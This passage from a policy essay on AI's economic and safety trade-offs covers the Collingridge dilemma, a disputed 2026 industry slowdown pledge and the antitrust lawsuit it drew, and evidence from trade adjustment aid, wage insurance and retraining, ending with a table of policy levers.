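In a 1980 book, the British academic David Collingridge described a more general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Some cars at the start of the 20th century, for example, ran on petrol and others on electricity, as Gans recounts. Petrol became the standard, and people have known for many decades that it pollutes more. But large numbers of drivers have only recently begun to switch to electric cars, because in the meantime countries had built refineries, filling stations and whole industries around the petrol engine.

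Suppose the cost of abandoning a technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years. If people take eight years to recognise its harm, abandoning it will cost 16. If better monitoring reveals the harm in four years, abandoning it will cost 4. It will also cost 4 if people still take eight years to recognise the harm but the cost doubles every four years. So policy can weaken the dilemma by helping people learn sooner or by keeping the technology easy to change. Collingridge put most of his hope in the second approach, because he doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough.

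For AI, this favours testing models before release and choosing arrangements that people can undo. A hospital that keeps staff who can work without its AI system pays for that every year, but it can stop using the system if something goes wrong. For the same reason, selling access to a model is better than releasing it for download. Tests can reveal some harms early, so the dilemma is milder in areas such as computer security than in areas such as the use of chatbots in schools.

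### Rivals who can't agree to slow down

Even when people foresee a harm, rivalry may stop them from acting. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, they earn 7 each, and if both race, they earn 6 each. A company that races alone earns 10 and leaves its rival with 2. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 6 although both would prefer 7. If racing carried a fine of 5, each would earn more by slowing down, whatever the other did.

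A government could impose that fine by law. The companies might also agree on it themselves, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies six days later. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

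*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawyers built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied that safety work needn't wait for an exemption. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

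The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a deal exists, because welcoming an essay isn't the same as agreeing to do anything. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the next joint statement. In the plaintiffs' view, the law blocks only private agreements, so they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. A company that slows down alone mostly falls behind, though, so the remaining option is government action.

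The government has shown little interest. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration has said it wants American laboratories to outpace China's. Senators had once secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because four leading companies that slowed down together would reduce a danger but also save money, and they might write safety rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow.

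Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Some suggested that companies ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. One cited a Supreme Court case about a professional society that had banned competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. An agreement to slow AI because competition is dangerous looks uncomfortably similar. Agreements to share test results or set technical standards look legally safer, and Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

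An American exemption wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If every American laboratory stopped, Chinese ones might catch up within months and then pull ahead, although they might also slow down with nobody to copy. The Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem by making membership more attractive than staying out. For AI, that would probably require the United States and China to agree first.

### What aid did for people who lost their jobs

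If governments can't change the order, they can still help the people who are harmed before the benefits arrive. The United States began trying this in 1962 with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered extended unemployment benefits and retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how the aid often didn't arrive. For more than six years after the programme began, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% over the next two years, after President Reagan took a harder line. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

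Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor compared participants with similar unemployed people who did not take part. After four years, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income during training that the programme left society $53,802 worse off per participant. The comparison may be unfair, because participants may have had worse prospects to begin with, and the period included the Great Recession.

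*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares otherwise similar workers whose applications went to lenient or strict government investigators. Which investigator a group of workers got was close to random. Using records on 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This suggests that one round of training won't protect a worker for the rest of a career, though that isn't necessarily a failure for a policy meant to help people through a gap.

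The same programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a job that paid less than their old one. It covered up to half of the lost wages for up to two years, with a cap of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Because other benefits also change at that age, it subtracts the difference found among workers whose applications the government had turned down.

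NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) finds that, in a sample of 76,500 workers, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. Earnings over the four years rose by more than $18,000, or 26%, mostly because people went back to work sooner. The extra taxes and lower unemployment payments more than covered the programme's cost. However, a chart in the paper shows that the simple comparison at age 50 gives a gain of only about $10,000, so much of the estimate depends on the correction for other benefits. Still, few programmes help people and pay for themselves, and even half the gain would be worthwhile.

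Workers just under 50 could still get TAA's retraining, so these results show the advantage of adding wage insurance to an offer of retraining. Four years may also be too short for the benefits of training to appear. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar effects in the long run. A Canadian trial offered a more generous subsidy but had only modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks.

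Retraining on its own has done less well in randomised trials. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews two large American ones. It reports that the first, which ran from 1987 to 1992, found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, although other analyses found modest gains for adult women. The programme in that trial served mainly disadvantaged people, so its results are a poor guide to how a laid-off accountant would fare. In the second trial, one-to-one job counselling helped, but training brought no gain within 30 months. Programmes that train people for particular local industries have much better results, though they may partly change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

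Scale may be the biggest problem. Competition from China eliminated up to 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. A programme worth $50,000 to each participant that reaches one displaced worker in ten is worth an average of $5,000 per displaced worker. A programme worth half as much to each participant that reached all of them would average $25,000. But expanding a programme that much could weaken its effects, because if thousands of people in one town have wage insurance, some will get jobs that others would have taken.

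None of this aid fits the harm that ADP's payroll records seem to show. Wage insurance compensates people for a fall in pay, and unemployment insurance usually requires a recent job, so neither is likely to help a graduate whom nobody has hired. If AI's main effect is to close off first jobs, governments will need something else, such as subsidies for employers who hire beginners.

Compensation can also protect the later benefits. Equitable Growth cites research finding that American counties with more approved TAA applications were less likely to ask for protection from imports. If aid has the same effect for AI, it could prevent the backlash that Bughin and van Zeebroeck feared.

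### "We must act now"

In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI's effects on the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The letter says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. It calls on leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

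The letter has four sentences and names no policy. That probably helped it attract so many signatures, because people who agree that something must happen could sign it whether they wanted a tax on automation, more retraining or faster growth. Its wording leans towards changing what AI does, but steering innovation has much less of a track record than helping people who have already lost their jobs.

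The concrete proposals mostly concern aid. Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* wants more generous unemployment insurance and several kinds of retraining, so that less depends on any one of them working. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special aid for people who lose jobs to AI, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* prefers targeted measures because it expects the effects to be uneven.

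TAA's history is a reason to help everyone who loses a job, not only those displaced by AI. Officials spent months or years deciding whether imports had caused each layoff, and proving that AI had would be harder still. Equitable Growth proposes a stronger safety net for all unemployed workers, with extra help for occupations at particular risk and automatic eligibility where possible. In 1974 Congress created a fund for trade aid that would grow with the problem, but the government never put it into operation. Equitable Growth revives the idea for AI and suggests that the people who profit most from the technology could pay for it.

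### Four levers and three mismatches

The table brings together the evidence on each lever. "None" means that no measured result or close precedent supports it.

| Lever | Job losses before productivity gains | Capabilities before safety methods | Attackers before defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the harm | Models only. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a temporary tax on automation gains society 0.20% of consumption | One precedent, the DNA pause of 1974–75. None for AI | Mixed. Ten weeks of secrecy gave programmers time to fix PHP2Shell, but attacks began before the fix |
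| Speed the benefit or defence | Factories and offices gained once firms reorganised. None for a policy that hastens this | Experiments. AI researchers reduced ten known kinds of failure in smaller models | Good for vaccines, where a purchase commitment seems to have saved about five years. Early for software |
| Stage access | None | None on whether it gives researchers enough time | Partial. Project Glasswing gave defenders about five months, too little to fix most reported flaws |
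| Compensate | Measured for trade. Wage insurance added $18,000 over four years, and TAA $50,000 over ten. None for AI | None, and impossible after a catastrophe that kills everyone | None |
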